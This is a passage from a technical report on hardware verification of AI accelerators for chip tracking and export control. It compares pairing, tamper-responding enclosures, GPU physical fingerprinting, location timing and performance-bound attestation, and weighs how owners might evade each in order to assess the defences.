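| Design | What it binds | What breaks the bond | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component pairing | Parts that store each other's public keys | Swapping a part without approval | Whether the original parts still work together |
| Signed platform record | A list of parts to one machine | A part that doesn't match the list | Whether the reported parts are the ones the factory installed |
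| Tamper-evident enclosure | Everything inside the casing | Opening it, which leaves a mark | Whether anyone has opened it, but only at the next inspection |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | The contents to a stored key | Sensors detect an opening and trigger the erasure of the key | A valid signature means the sensors have detected nothing |
| Key-generating enclosure | The contents to the structure of the casing | Damage that changes the key | A valid signature means the casing was intact when it last produced the key |

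### Parts that check each other

In component pairing, the factory gives each part a key and a record of its partners' public keys. The parts authenticate one another when the machine starts, and do not run if a partner is missing or its key is not on record. Apple does this in the iPhone, whose main processor does not accept a fingerprint sensor from another phone.

The effect of binding two parts depends on which one checks the other. Suppose a security chip on the board holds the registered identity and signs only after a fresh response from the die it was paired with. If a technician moves the package abroad, the board left behind will fail the location check. The verifier would detect the transplant but not prevent it, because the die could still compute on a new board. If instead the die will not run without its original security chip, the old board may go on passing location checks,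 but the package is useless abroad. Checks in both directions would expose the transplant and make the moved package useless.

This works only if the parts have to be close together. Pairing messages are ordinary data, so an owner might leave the security chip in Malaysia and let it exchange messages with its die over the internet. The parts therefore have to time each other's answers, as a landmark does. A round-trip limit of 10 microseconds would keep them within 1.5 kilometres, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Two chips on one board could meet a much stricter limit.

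Manufacturers could extend pairing to whole clusters. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using encrypted links to verify which accelerators are working together. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a protocol in which the operator declares which devices will communicate. Each device then obtains the public keys of the others on its list and sends them a session key that only they can decrypt. A substitute accelerator could not read the traffic until the operator declared the change.

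Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power, and all the traffic to its memory about 11%. As a rough guide, they think AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. By that standard, pairing GPUs with one another looks acceptable but encrypting the memory traffic does not, though the H100's memory is already in the same package as the die.

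### Signed lists of parts

A platform certificate is a signed record of the parts in a particular machine. *SEDAT* (2021), a proposal for checking devices through their TPMs, creates these certificates with a tool from the US National Security Agency. The verifier stores each certificate as a template for later checks. One intended use is to catch counterfeit or substituted devices on the way from the assembly line to the customer.

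There, the customer wants to know about a swap, but in chip tracking the customer may have made it. The registry therefore has to hold the template and cannot trust the customer's software to report which parts are present. The evidence is much stronger if each part on the list can sign a challenge, but even then a machine with unlisted parts will run. Platform records therefore do little to prevent a transplant, though they are convenient for repairs because a technician can replace a part and the manufacturer can sign a new list.

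### Enclosures that react when someone opens them

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. They call the system a flexHEG. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can sign statements about the chip's location or work. If sensors detect tampering, the system wipes its secrets, including the signing key. Designers could also have it permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses on it.

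An enclosure deters chip substitution better if it disables the die when someone breaks in than if it only wipes its key. After a wipe alone, the verifier notices that a registered accelerator has stopped responding, but the owner still has a working die and can run it in secret elsewhere. Disabling the die removes most of the reason to break in.

A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler and probably needs no battery. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. They accept that people can defeat some of these seals, but doubt that anyone could do it undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. Their view is plausible if the owner does not control the cameras.

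A key-generating enclosure derives a secret key from its own casing. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies an envelope of 18.5 by 9 centimetres that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 fine copper electrodes. Small manufacturing variations affect the capacitance (the ability to store charge) wherever the electrodes cross. A circuit measures 128 differences between these capacitances and turns them into a key, which the board needs to decrypt its other secrets. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two electrodes and changes the measurements. The envelope needs no battery, unlike the older meshes that guard a stored key.

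The main difficulty is distinguishing damage from ordinary temperature changes. The measurements drift as the envelope warms up, so the circuit has to correct some errors to reproduce the same key. If it corrects too many, it will also correct the errors caused by a drill hole. Garb and colleagues designed an error-correcting code that offers 100 bits of security from a 306-bit secret, and tested it in simulation. Their temperature data run from −20 to 60 °C. An enclosure around a B200, which can give off 1,200 watts, might have to work at higher temperatures.

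Destroying the key disables the die only if the die needs something encrypted with that key. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's firmware, but warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device.

The protection has to cover the die, whatever mechanism binds the parts. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection of an accelerator's computing cores as well as its security components, because the cores handle unencrypted data. The requirement is meant to preserve secrecy, but it would also help prevent the die from being separated from its identity.

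It is unclear how well the best enclosures would resist a government. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but Petrie and Aarne think states probably could. For a treaty between rivals, they suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one of them. Each bloc could then trust the layer it built. The extra layer might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

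### How much to put inside

The enclosure could surround a chip, a board, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne point out that a chip-sized enclosure can be added early in the supply chain, and that tampering with the chip's logic would probably take advanced equipment. The enclosure also has to let heat out. If it sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through it. They propose passing air through a metal foam that blocks any direct line of sight, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

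Data cables have to cross the boundary too, and the guarantee processor must encrypt their data if anyone could read or alter it outside. A larger boundary reduces this work because more links stay inside. It is also quicker to design because it can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack instead of fitting closely around one model of chip. But a single breach then exposes many GPUs, and a single failure may require opening the whole enclosure.

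Avellar and Grunewald cite a GPU replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, the probability that an enclosure with *n* GPUs contains at least one that needs replacing within a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)^*n*. The rate could be much higher under heavy use. TrendForce reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, GPU and memory faults caused 220 interruptions in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs a year. Many of these faults need only a reset, so 9% is a high estimate of the replacement rate.

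| Boundary | GPUs inside | At 0.45% a year | At 9% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chip or board | 1 | 0.45% | 9% |
| Tray | 8 | 3.5% | 53% |
| Rack | 72 | 28% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that GPUs fail independently, and they leave out fans, power supplies and network cards. If nobody could reopen a tray, and owners retired the whole tray after one failure, a fleet of a million GPUs in trays of eight would lose about 35,000 GPUs a year, of which roughly 4,500 would be faulty.

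Petrie and Aarne propose including spares, as makers of solid-state drives do. If a sealed rack of 72 GPUs could do its job with any 68 of them, it would have about a 98% chance of lasting five years at the lower failure rate. At the higher rate, it would lose about 27 GPUs in that time. Spares work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, which connects its GPUs through central switches, than with Google's AI chips, which are linked in a grid where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

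A boundary around the chip or board seems best for tracking. It keeps the valuable parts together and lets staff replace one accelerator without affecting the identities of its neighbours.

### 5G CATS and the removable tracker

*5G CATS* would add a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and an interlock to the GPU's package. A verifier sends timed challenges through a private 5G cell that a licensed carrier runs at the approved site. After each good answer, the verifier returns a signed "lease" with an expiry time. The interlock lets the GPU compute only while the lease is current, so a GPU that loses its radio link soon stops.

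In simulations of a cell with a single device, the system rejected every answer that had travelled through an extra 300 kilometres of fibre. This timing result does not show whether an owner could separate the tracker from the GPU, because the proposal assumes that the package resists tampering.

The designers put everything in the package because otherwise an owner could lengthen the link between the radio and the key. But the tracker could still be on a different die from the GPU. If someone managed to open the package and leave only the radio at the approved site, the owner would gain little, since answers from a distant GPU would arrive late. Leaving the cryptographic engine there too would be more serious, because it could answer on time. The owner might then forward the leases to the interlock abroad, since the verifier times only the answers.

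The engine and the interlock should therefore share a die, preferably the GPU's. The radio could then be a separate part, because moving it would only delay the answers. As *5G CATS* stands, its resistance to a transplant depends on how hard the package is to open, which nobody has tested.

Any added part raises the same concern. Petrie and colleagues say it is very difficult to ensure that nobody can swap out a flexHEG chip in a military drone during a conflict. Petrie and Aarne also warn that parts fitted after manufacture may be easier to separate from an accelerator than built-in ones. But the built-in version would take longer. They estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development until accelerators with it replaced those without it in frontier AI work.

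*5G CATS* also tested, on simulated data, an earlier design's rule of erasing a chip's key after one failed check. The rule permanently locked 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check. A false alarm is also permanent when an enclosure destroys its accelerator. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, owners of a million accelerators worth $30,000 each would lose $30 million of hardware annually.

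### Who may approve a repair

Pairing gives power to whoever can approve a new combination of parts. If only Nvidia could approve combinations for its GPUs, it could decide which repairers stay in business, what they charge and how long an old model remains repairable. Oregon restricted parts pairing in many consumer devices in 2024 because of similar concerns. Pairing could shut down the Chinese companies that repair banned GPUs, which might please American officials, but it could also shut out independent repairers in Malaysia or Brazil.

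One remedy is to let an unapproved combination of parts run and report the mismatch to the registry. Compulsory pairing with the board is hard to justify for a GPU like the H100, whose key is in the die. It is easier to justify when the key is on a separate part.

Approval is a security risk as well as a commercial one, because anyone who can approve a repair can also approve a transplant. Prosecutors allege that insiders at Super Micro helped with smuggling, so a manufacturer's staff may not be a sufficient safeguard. Petrie and colleagues would allow a flexHEG's rules to depend on the consent of several parties, up to a quorum of states. A registry could similarly require both the manufacturer and an outside auditor to sign each new pairing.

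### Replacements in a registry of a million chips

The 0.45% figure comes from Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days at an American supercomputing centre. Staff replaced four A100s and two H100s over 11.7 million GPU-hours, or about 1,336 GPU-years. At that rate, a registry of one million chips would process about 4,500 replacements a year, or 12 a day.

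Six replacements are not many to base a forecast on. If they happened at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.98%, or 1,600 to 9,800 replacements a year. The GPUs were also busy only about half the time or less. Older hardware was far less reliable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the Titan supercomputer (2012 to 2019), whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing.

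| Basis for the estimate | Rate per year | Changes per million chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| All six replacements | 0.45% | 4,500 |
| The two H100s alone | 0.83% | 8,300 |
| GPU and memory faults in Meta's training run | 9% | 90,000 |
| Failures in Titan, as *GATE* estimates them | 30% | 300,000 |

An owner could hide false reports of dead chips among real ones. Suppose the registry knows that the true failure rate is 0.45% a year. An owner of 10,000 chips should report about 45 replacements a year, and the number will rarely exceed 58 by chance. If the registry investigates only higher totals, the owner can add about 13 false reports in an average year without triggering an investigation.

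Small owners can falsely report a larger share of their chips dead without drawing attention. An owner of 100 chips would expect to replace about one every two years, but two in one year would not be unusual. If the registry investigates an owner only after three reports in a year, 100 shell companies with 100 chips each could report 200 dead chips a year, when honest companies would report about 45. The registry would detect the fraud only if it knew that the companies were connected, or if it compared the failure rate of all small owners with that of large ones. False reports would also inflate the registry's estimate of the normal failure rate.

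Attestation cannot settle many of these cases. The four A100s that Cui and colleagues counted had failed to start, so they probably could not have signed a final statement. The two H100s had memory faults and might still have been able to sign one. A registry that required a final signature from every failed chip would reject many honest reports.

The registry could demand the chip instead. Owners would keep every failed accelerator until the registry decided whether to examine it. Examining one in ten would mean about 450 examinations a year at the lowest failure rate in the table, and 9,000 at Meta's rate. If an owner filed 50 false reports, there would be a 99.5% chance that the registry asked for at least one of the missing chips. With two false reports, the chance would be only 19%, so the shell companies would still be hard to catch one by one.

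The examiner would also have to identify the individual die, because an owner could hand in a relabelled dead accelerator in place of the healthy one.

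## Recognising a chip by its physical variations

An examiner who receives a relabelled chip might still recognise the die, provided the chip runs. Factories cannot make two dies exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. A physical fingerprint is a record of these differences that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model. It doesn't rely on a stored key, which an owner could extract or a factory could copy.

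### Why two chips of one model differ

Two dies of the same design differ slightly in the voltages at which their transistors switch and in how long signals take to pass through the transistors. These variations change how fast each die can run and how much current it leaks, according to *ClusterBench* (2026), a paper on testing computing clusters. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports an average performance variation of 8% among GPUs of the same model at five American computing centres. *PAL* (2024), a paper on scheduling work across GPUs, found that slow GPUs stay slow and that temperature explains only part of the difference.

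A physically unclonable function, or PUF, uses such variations to identify a chip. Given a challenge, it produces a response that the same chip can repeat but other chips cannot match. According to *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025), the idea dates from 2002, when Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through a token full of randomly placed particles and used the resulting speckle pattern as an identifier. Another group proposed a silicon version the same year.

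For example, each cell in a chip's fast memory (SRAM) settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and most cells settle at the same value every time. The pattern differs from chip to chip, as *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) explains. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read this pattern from 17 GPUs on Nvidia GTX 295 graphics cards. Two readings from the same GPU differed in about 5% of their bits, while readings from different GPUs differed in 40% to 60%. But a later Nvidia driver cleared much of the memory before anyone could read it, and the method did not work on a newer card.

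Van Aubel and colleagues warned that anyone with full control of a computer could read its pattern and impersonate the machine. In chip tracking, the owner has that control. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026), a survey of 37 PUFs that need only software, distinguishes weak PUFs, which have few possible responses, from strong PUFs, which have very many. An owner could record every response of a weak PUF, move the chip and replay the recording. Tracking therefore needs a strong PUF, with too many possible challenges for anyone to record every response.

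Before the chip is sold, the verifier enrols it by choosing some challenges at random, running them on the chip and storing the responses. After the sale, the verifier sends one of these challenges, and the chip measures itself again and returns the new response. The verifier accepts the chip if this response is close enough to the stored one, then discards that challenge. The stored responses must stay secret, because anyone with a copy could answer for the chip.

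### DrawnApart and the privacy research behind it

The main methods for fingerprinting individual GPUs come from research on how websites track their visitors. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) showed that a web page could distinguish computers with the same hardware and software by timing their GPUs. The page makes the GPU draw several points at once, with a slow calculation for one point and a trivial one for the rest, so the total time depends mostly on the circuits that handle the slow point. Repeating this with a different slow point each time produces a list of times that reflects the speeds of different parts of the GPU.

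The researchers tested 88 devices of nine types. Among ten computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics cards, the method identified the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. Among 23 computers with an older Intel processor, its best result was 63.7%.

In a small transplant test, the researchers also swapped the hard drives of two computers, and the method still identified each computer by its processor. When they put the drives back and swapped the processors, which contained the GPUs, the identities moved with the processors, although the rest of each computer was unchanged. This behaviour suits a registry because the fingerprint stays with the part that does the computing.

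Results were much weaker outside the laboratory. The team collected data from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. With ten earlier sets of measurements from each device, the method matched a new set to the right device 9.2% of the time, compared with the 0.05% expected by chance. That accuracy is useful to an advertiser who can combine it with other clues, but a registry that relied on it would reject most honest owners.

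Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, later identified individual devices among 500 with 70% accuracy. They recorded the order in which different parts of a GPU got access to a shared counter. Tee and Happel adapted this method to AI accelerators.

### A race to increment a counter

An Nvidia GPU divides its arithmetic circuits among streaming multiprocessors (SMs), of which an H200 has 132. In Tee and Happel's test, each SM runs one thread (a single sequence of instructions) at a time. All these threads try to read the same counter and add one to it. The GPU handles their requests one by one, so the number each thread reads shows its place in the order. Small differences between chips affect that order. The program repeats the process many times and joins the results into one long list of numbers,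 which is the fingerprint.

The verifier's challenge is a seed, a number that sets the program's random choices. The seed determines which thread each SM enters in a race and how long that thread waits before starting. A different seed therefore produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Tee and Happel confirmed this on eight GPUs with 16 seeds.

To compare two fingerprints *a* and *b*, they add up the differences between corresponding numbers:

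*D*(*a*, *b*) = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|

A small *D* suggests that both fingerprints came from the same chip. The main experiment used 24 rented H200s and ran two seeds ten times each on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrolment record and two as later checks. The closest enrolled fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time with a single check, and 100% with the better match of two checks.

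This is good evidence that software can measure differences between H200s. But the experiment matched each run to the closest of 24 known GPUs, and there is always a closest match, even for a GPU that nobody enrolled. A registry has to decide whether a chip is the one it is presented as, so it needs a maximum acceptable *D*. A genuine chip could exceed that maximum, because Tee and Happel found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot. If 1.2% of genuine chips failed the check, the same share as the single-run errors, a registry of a million chips would have 12,000 false alarms in each full check.

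Enrolment would also take time. An owner could save the answer to any seed the verifier had already used, so each check needs a new seed. Daily checks for five years would use about 1,800 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the factory would have to run each chip for almost 12 hours. Weekly checks would need less than two hours.

A fingerprint reduces the need to trust the manufacturer. Two rival governments could each enrol the same chip with their own secret seeds before it was sold, so neither would have to rely on keys that Nvidia had installed. But each would need access to every chip before delivery.

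### Slow fingerprints and precise timing

Tee and Happel want the same answer to prove both identity and location. The verifier would subtract the expected running time from the total delay, so each millisecond of uncertainty in the running time adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty to the distance.

If the running time varies by 1%, a run of 2.9 seconds can vary by 29 milliseconds. The verifier has to accept the slowest honest answers, so an owner whose chip finishes 29 milliseconds earlier can use that time to send the answer from further away. The chip could be up to 2,900 kilometres further away than the verifier thinks, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. To keep this error below 100 kilometres, the verifier would need to know the running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%.

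Deliberate acceleration would be worse. An owner who raised the chip's clock speed or improved the program enough to finish 5% sooner would gain 145 milliseconds, equivalent to 14,500 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise both risks but do not report how much the running time varied. A higher clock speed might also change the fingerprint and expose the owner, but this would need testing.

If the verifier instead timed a quick signature and asked for the fingerprint separately, a decoy in Singapore with an extracted key could sign on time while the real chip produced the fingerprint in China.

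Splitting the fingerprint into many short races might work better. The verifier would time each exchange and send a new seed only after receiving the previous answer. A 1% variation in a 2.9-millisecond race corresponds to a distance of only 2.9 kilometres, and a thousand such races would take as much computing time as one long run. But nobody has shown that such short races provide enough information for a fingerprint, and Tee and Happel's program has to warm up the GPU before measuring. Laor and Oren (2025) also worked on faster GPU fingerprinting in *LockedApart*, but for web browsers.

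### Maps of memory delay

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each SM takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. An SM far from the circuits that hold the data waits longer. Only one SM reads at a time, so the others do not disturb the measurement. The result is a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each region of memory.

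These maps are stable over short periods. Alpay and Alpay ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 maps. The typical delay for an SM varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first.

Their identity test is less convincing. It assigned every SM's measurements to the right GPU, but it compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, with 170 and 188 SMs and different amounts of cache, the fast memory on the die. The result does not show that two RTX 5090s can be distinguished. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite earlier work for that claim.

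A companion paper, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026), partly fills the gap by comparing two L40s, a data-centre model. The two GPUs' average delays were 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. After correcting for that difference, the delays of corresponding SMs typically differed by about 12 cycles, over a thousand times the measurement noise. The method distinguished the two GPUs every time.

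Two GPUs are too few to show that every L40 is unique. Alpay and Başaran suspect that part of the difference between the two comes from disabled SMs. An L40's die has 144 SMs, but Nvidia enables only 142, and the disabled pair can vary from one GPU to another. There are 10,296 possible pairs, so distinguishing millions of chips would also require manufacturing variation.

### Replaying a recorded map

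A map that never changes makes a chip easy to recognise, but it also makes it easy to pass off an old recording as a new measurement. Alpay and Alpay describe no challenge chosen by the verifier to prevent this. Their program combines the map, its settings and the network timings into a certificate protected by cryptographic hashes, which are short summaries that change if anyone edits the data. The hashes can reveal later editing but cannot show that the GPU took the measurements today.

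This matters less for the customers Alpay and Alpay have in mind, who rent a GPU and run the program themselves, because a dishonest cloud company would have to interfere with the program while it ran. In chip tracking, the owner under suspicion runs the program and sends the result. Alpay and Alpay argue that a machine answering in the GPU's place could not reproduce the GPU's map, but the owner could save the map, ship the GPU abroad and leave an ordinary computer to return the saved copy.

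Asking for a random part of the map would not solve the problem. Alpay and Başaran's full map of an L40 has 142 × 256 entries, about 36,000 numbers, which fit easily on any computer. An owner hardly needs to store them all, because the regular structure that makes the map stable also makes it predictable. A formula that adds one number for the SM and another for the part of the cache explains 87% of the variation, and one more term raises this to 98%.

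Tee and Happel's seeds offer better protection because an owner cannot store the answers to a practically unlimited number of races. This does not rule out the owner calculating those answers.

### Recognising the model and both of its dies

Delay maps may be more useful for checking what kind of GPU is present. Alpay and Alpay spread their measurements across most of the GPU's main memory and looked for groups of SMs with similar delays. An older V100 had no clear groups. An H200 had two groups of 66 SMs, and each group took 31 cycles longer to reach memory on the other side. A B200 had two groups of 74, and crossing between its two dies added 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds.

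It is uncertain which of the B200's two dies holds the signing key, and a signature may come from one die alone. A genuine map like the one in the B200 result requires both dies and a working link between them. A verifier could therefore ask for both a signature and a map, as long as the owner could not send a recorded map.

Alpay and Alpay tested one GPU of each of these three types, so it is unclear how much maps vary between GPUs of the same model. They also did not compare closely related models such as the H100 and H200. In an extended version of *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) also use GPU timings to detect a device that reports the wrong model. Monfared and colleagues identify a GPU's model from small rounding errors in its arithmetic. Those errors are the same on every GPU of that model, so this method cannot detect the replacement of one H200 with another.

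### Where the location tests leave a gap

Alpay and Alpay also tested whether network timing could confirm a GPU's location. In a first test, a server in Sofia measured the delay to 30 known points. The smallest circle drawn from these delays had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

Measuring delays to the server from many places worked much better. For the B200, 169 devices in RIPE Atlas, a public measurement network, sent messages to the server. One reported an impossibly short delay, probably because its listed location was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, so the server could be at most 79 kilometres from it. A similar test placed a V100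 within 270 kilometres of its declared site.

But these messages went to an open network port on the server, which could reply without the GPU calculating anything. The test therefore located the server's network connection, the delay map identified a GPU, and only the certificate linked the two. An owner could leave the server in place and attach an old map. Closing this gap would require timing an answer that only the GPU could produce, but a full map of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so the conflict between slow fingerprints and precise timing returns.

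### Uniqueness across millions of chips

The tests so far cover few devices, and accuracy tends to fall as the number grows:

| Test | Devices | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alpay and Başaran | 2 L40s | 100% | 50% |
| Laor and colleagues, laboratory | 10 computers with GTX 1650s | 95.8% | 10% |
| Tee and Happel, one run | 24 H200s | 98.8% | 4.2% |
| Tee and Happel, better of two | 24 H200s | 100% | 4.2% |
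| Hohentanner and colleagues | 500 devices | 70% | 0.2% |
| Laor and colleagues, volunteers | 2,550 devices in the whole study | 9.2% | 0.05% |

The methods and conditions differ, so the table does not show how quickly any one method gets worse. Tee and Happel expect a larger registry to need more fingerprints per chip.

The 24 GPUs tested form 276 pairs. Even if the better of two runs confused no pair, a test of that size could easily miss a confusion rate of 1%. At that rate, an owner of 1,000 registered H200s could expect each one to pass for about ten others. The owner might then keep a small part of the fleet to answer for the rest and move the others abroad. The verifier could prevent this by challenging all 1,000 at once. Because each run takes 2.9 seconds, a chip answering for ten others would miss most of its deadlines.

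### Stability with age and temperature

An accelerator may run for five years, about 7,000 times as long as Alpay and Alpay's test. The best long-term evidence comes from much simpler chips. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) tracked the start-up memory patterns of 16 small Arduino computers for two years. The number of bits that differed from the original reading rose by 19.3%. If 50 bits in 1,000 had differed at first, about 60 would have differed at the end, which a verifier could tolerate. But these computers ran under normal conditions, whereas a data-centre GPU is under far more electrical and thermal stress.

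Changes in workload can also affect recognition. Alpay and Başaran trained a program to recognise which SM of an L40 it was running on. It was nearly always right on an idle GPU, but only 8.5% of the time under heavy load. Retraining it on data from a busy GPU raised this to 91.4%. Each SM's average delay hardly changed, so the overall map remained recognisable, but its finer details did not. A registry would have to enrol each chip under the conditions in which it planned to check it, or under several sets of conditions.

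Tee and Happel have yet to show that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport and restarts and across a range of temperatures. A software update, such as a new driver, might also change the fingerprint by altering how the GPU schedules threads. If an update changed every fingerprint, the registry would have to re-enrol millions of chips while their owners held them, and a dishonest owner could enrol a different chip.

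### Resistance to simulation

An owner can imitate a chip without making an exact physical copy, by predicting its responses before the deadline. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) describes machine-learning models that do this as a central threat to strong PUFs. An attacker records many challenges and responses, trains a model on them and then uses it to predict the response to a new challenge.

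The owner of an H200 is well placed to try, because Tee and Happel have published their program and the owner can run it with any seed. At 2.9 seconds a run, one GPU could produce about 30,000 examples a day. The verifier cannot limit the number of runs, since they take place on the owner's machine. The model would only need to come as close to the true fingerprint as the chip's own noisy measurements do.

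No published attack has predicted these races, but that is weak evidence of security for a method that appeared in 2026. Attackers have to design each attack for a particular PUF (*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, 2026), and they have had years to study the classic designs. Tee and Happel call for repeated attempts to break their method. They also suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had learned to simulate one could not be sure of passing the next check. The verifier would have to run the reserve programs on every chip before sale without letting anyone copy them.

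Until such tests exist, a fingerprint is more useful alongside a key than in place of one. An owner would then have to both extract the key and simulate the chip to substitute another without being detected.

### What moves with the fingerprint

The counter race and the delay maps both depend on the SMs and the connections between them, all of which are on the die. Maps that cover the main memory also depend on the memory in the package. If a technician moved an H200 package to another board, the fingerprint should move with it, and nothing would be left on the old board to measure. The processor swap in the DrawnApart study supports this, but none of these studies involved moving a data-centre GPU to a new board. Different cooling or a different power supply might alter the fingerprint slightly, so a legitimate repair could cause a false alarm.

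A fingerprint therefore reveals little about the board or the server, and it may not reveal damage inside the package. The counter race uses very little memory and could give the right result on a GPU with some of its memory disabled. A map of the whole memory would be more likely to reveal the fault, but even that measures delay rather than how much work the accelerator can do.

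## Testing that a full working accelerator gives the answer

In performance-bound attestation, a verifier accepts a device's signature only if the device also completes a task that needs a full accelerator within a time limit. A security chip on its own or a die separated from its memory can sign a challenge, but could not finish a well-chosen task in time.

### Building the test

A performance test adds a calculation and a deadline to ordinary attestation:

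1. The verifier sends a fresh random seed. The device expands it into the inputs of a large calculation, such as two matrices (grids of numbers) to multiply. Nobody can work out the answer in advance without knowing the seed.
2. The device does the calculation. A small processor could do it too, but would need much longer.
3. The device signs the seed and a short hash of the result with its identity key, which links the answer to one entry in the registry.
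4. The verifier stops the clock when the signature arrives and rejects it if it is late. Checking the result itself can wait.

If a full accelerator needs time *t* for the task, and a message needs time *r* to travel to the declared site and back, the deadline should be slightly more than *t* + *r*. Weak hardware at the declared site misses that deadline, and so does a full accelerator too far away.

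Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that equipment is operational, but none of the ten near-term methods they list includes a test that a full working accelerator gives the answer.

### SAGE's timed checksum

Timed tasks were first used to detect altered software on ordinary processors. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues brought the idea to GPUs in *SAGE* (2022). They wanted to run a program safely on an Nvidia A100 that might already contain malicious code.

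In SAGE, a protected program on the server's main processor sends a separate challenge to each of the A100's 108 streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor computes a checksum over the test's own code, reading it in an order that depends on the challenge. The calculation runs at about 99% of the GPU's peak speed, so any steps an attacker adds make it take longer.

An honest run took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and expected it to reject about 0.5% of honest runs. They then added one instruction that did nothing to a loop of 428 instructions. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest altered run, at 0.4966 seconds, exceeded the limit.

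This is good evidence that a task can fill a GPU so completely that a little extra work shows up in the timing. But this version left out the defence of self-modifying code. With that defence, the A100 reached only 75% of its peak speed, which leaves an attacker more room to hide extra instructions.

SAGE would also be impractical for tracking millions of chips. Its verifier must be in the same machine as the GPU, and it checks each answer by repeating the whole calculation on an ordinary processor. This took 21.6 seconds on one server and 102 seconds on another. Even at the faster speed, checking one answer from each of a million accelerators would take one server 250 days.

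### Four tests from Monfared and colleagues

Monfared and colleagues designed tests for a remote verifier and chose tasks that take less computation to check. Each task exercises a different part of the GPU.

To solve a **hash puzzle**, the GPU tries inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. Each attempt uses enough memory to put ordinary processors at a disadvantage. The solving time depends partly on luck, and in 1,000 solutions on an Nvidia T4, the times followed an exponential distribution. One quick answer is therefore weak evidence of the GPU's speed.

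**Sequential delay functions** remove the luck. The GPU squares a number *g* again and again, *T* times in all, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number *N*:

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra chips cannot speed up a chain. A short proof lets the verifier check the answer without repeating the work. Since one chain would use very little of the GPU, the team ran 256 chains at once on the T4. The times were much more consistent than those for hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to *T*. But the squarings run on general-purpose circuits, while more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which mostly runs on specialised circuits called tensor cores.

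**Matrix multiplication** tests the tensor cores directly. An H100 multiplied pairs of 32,768 × 32,768 matrices until the hash of a product fell below a target. The number of multiplications this takes depends on luck, but a verifier could avoid that by asking for a fixed number of products.

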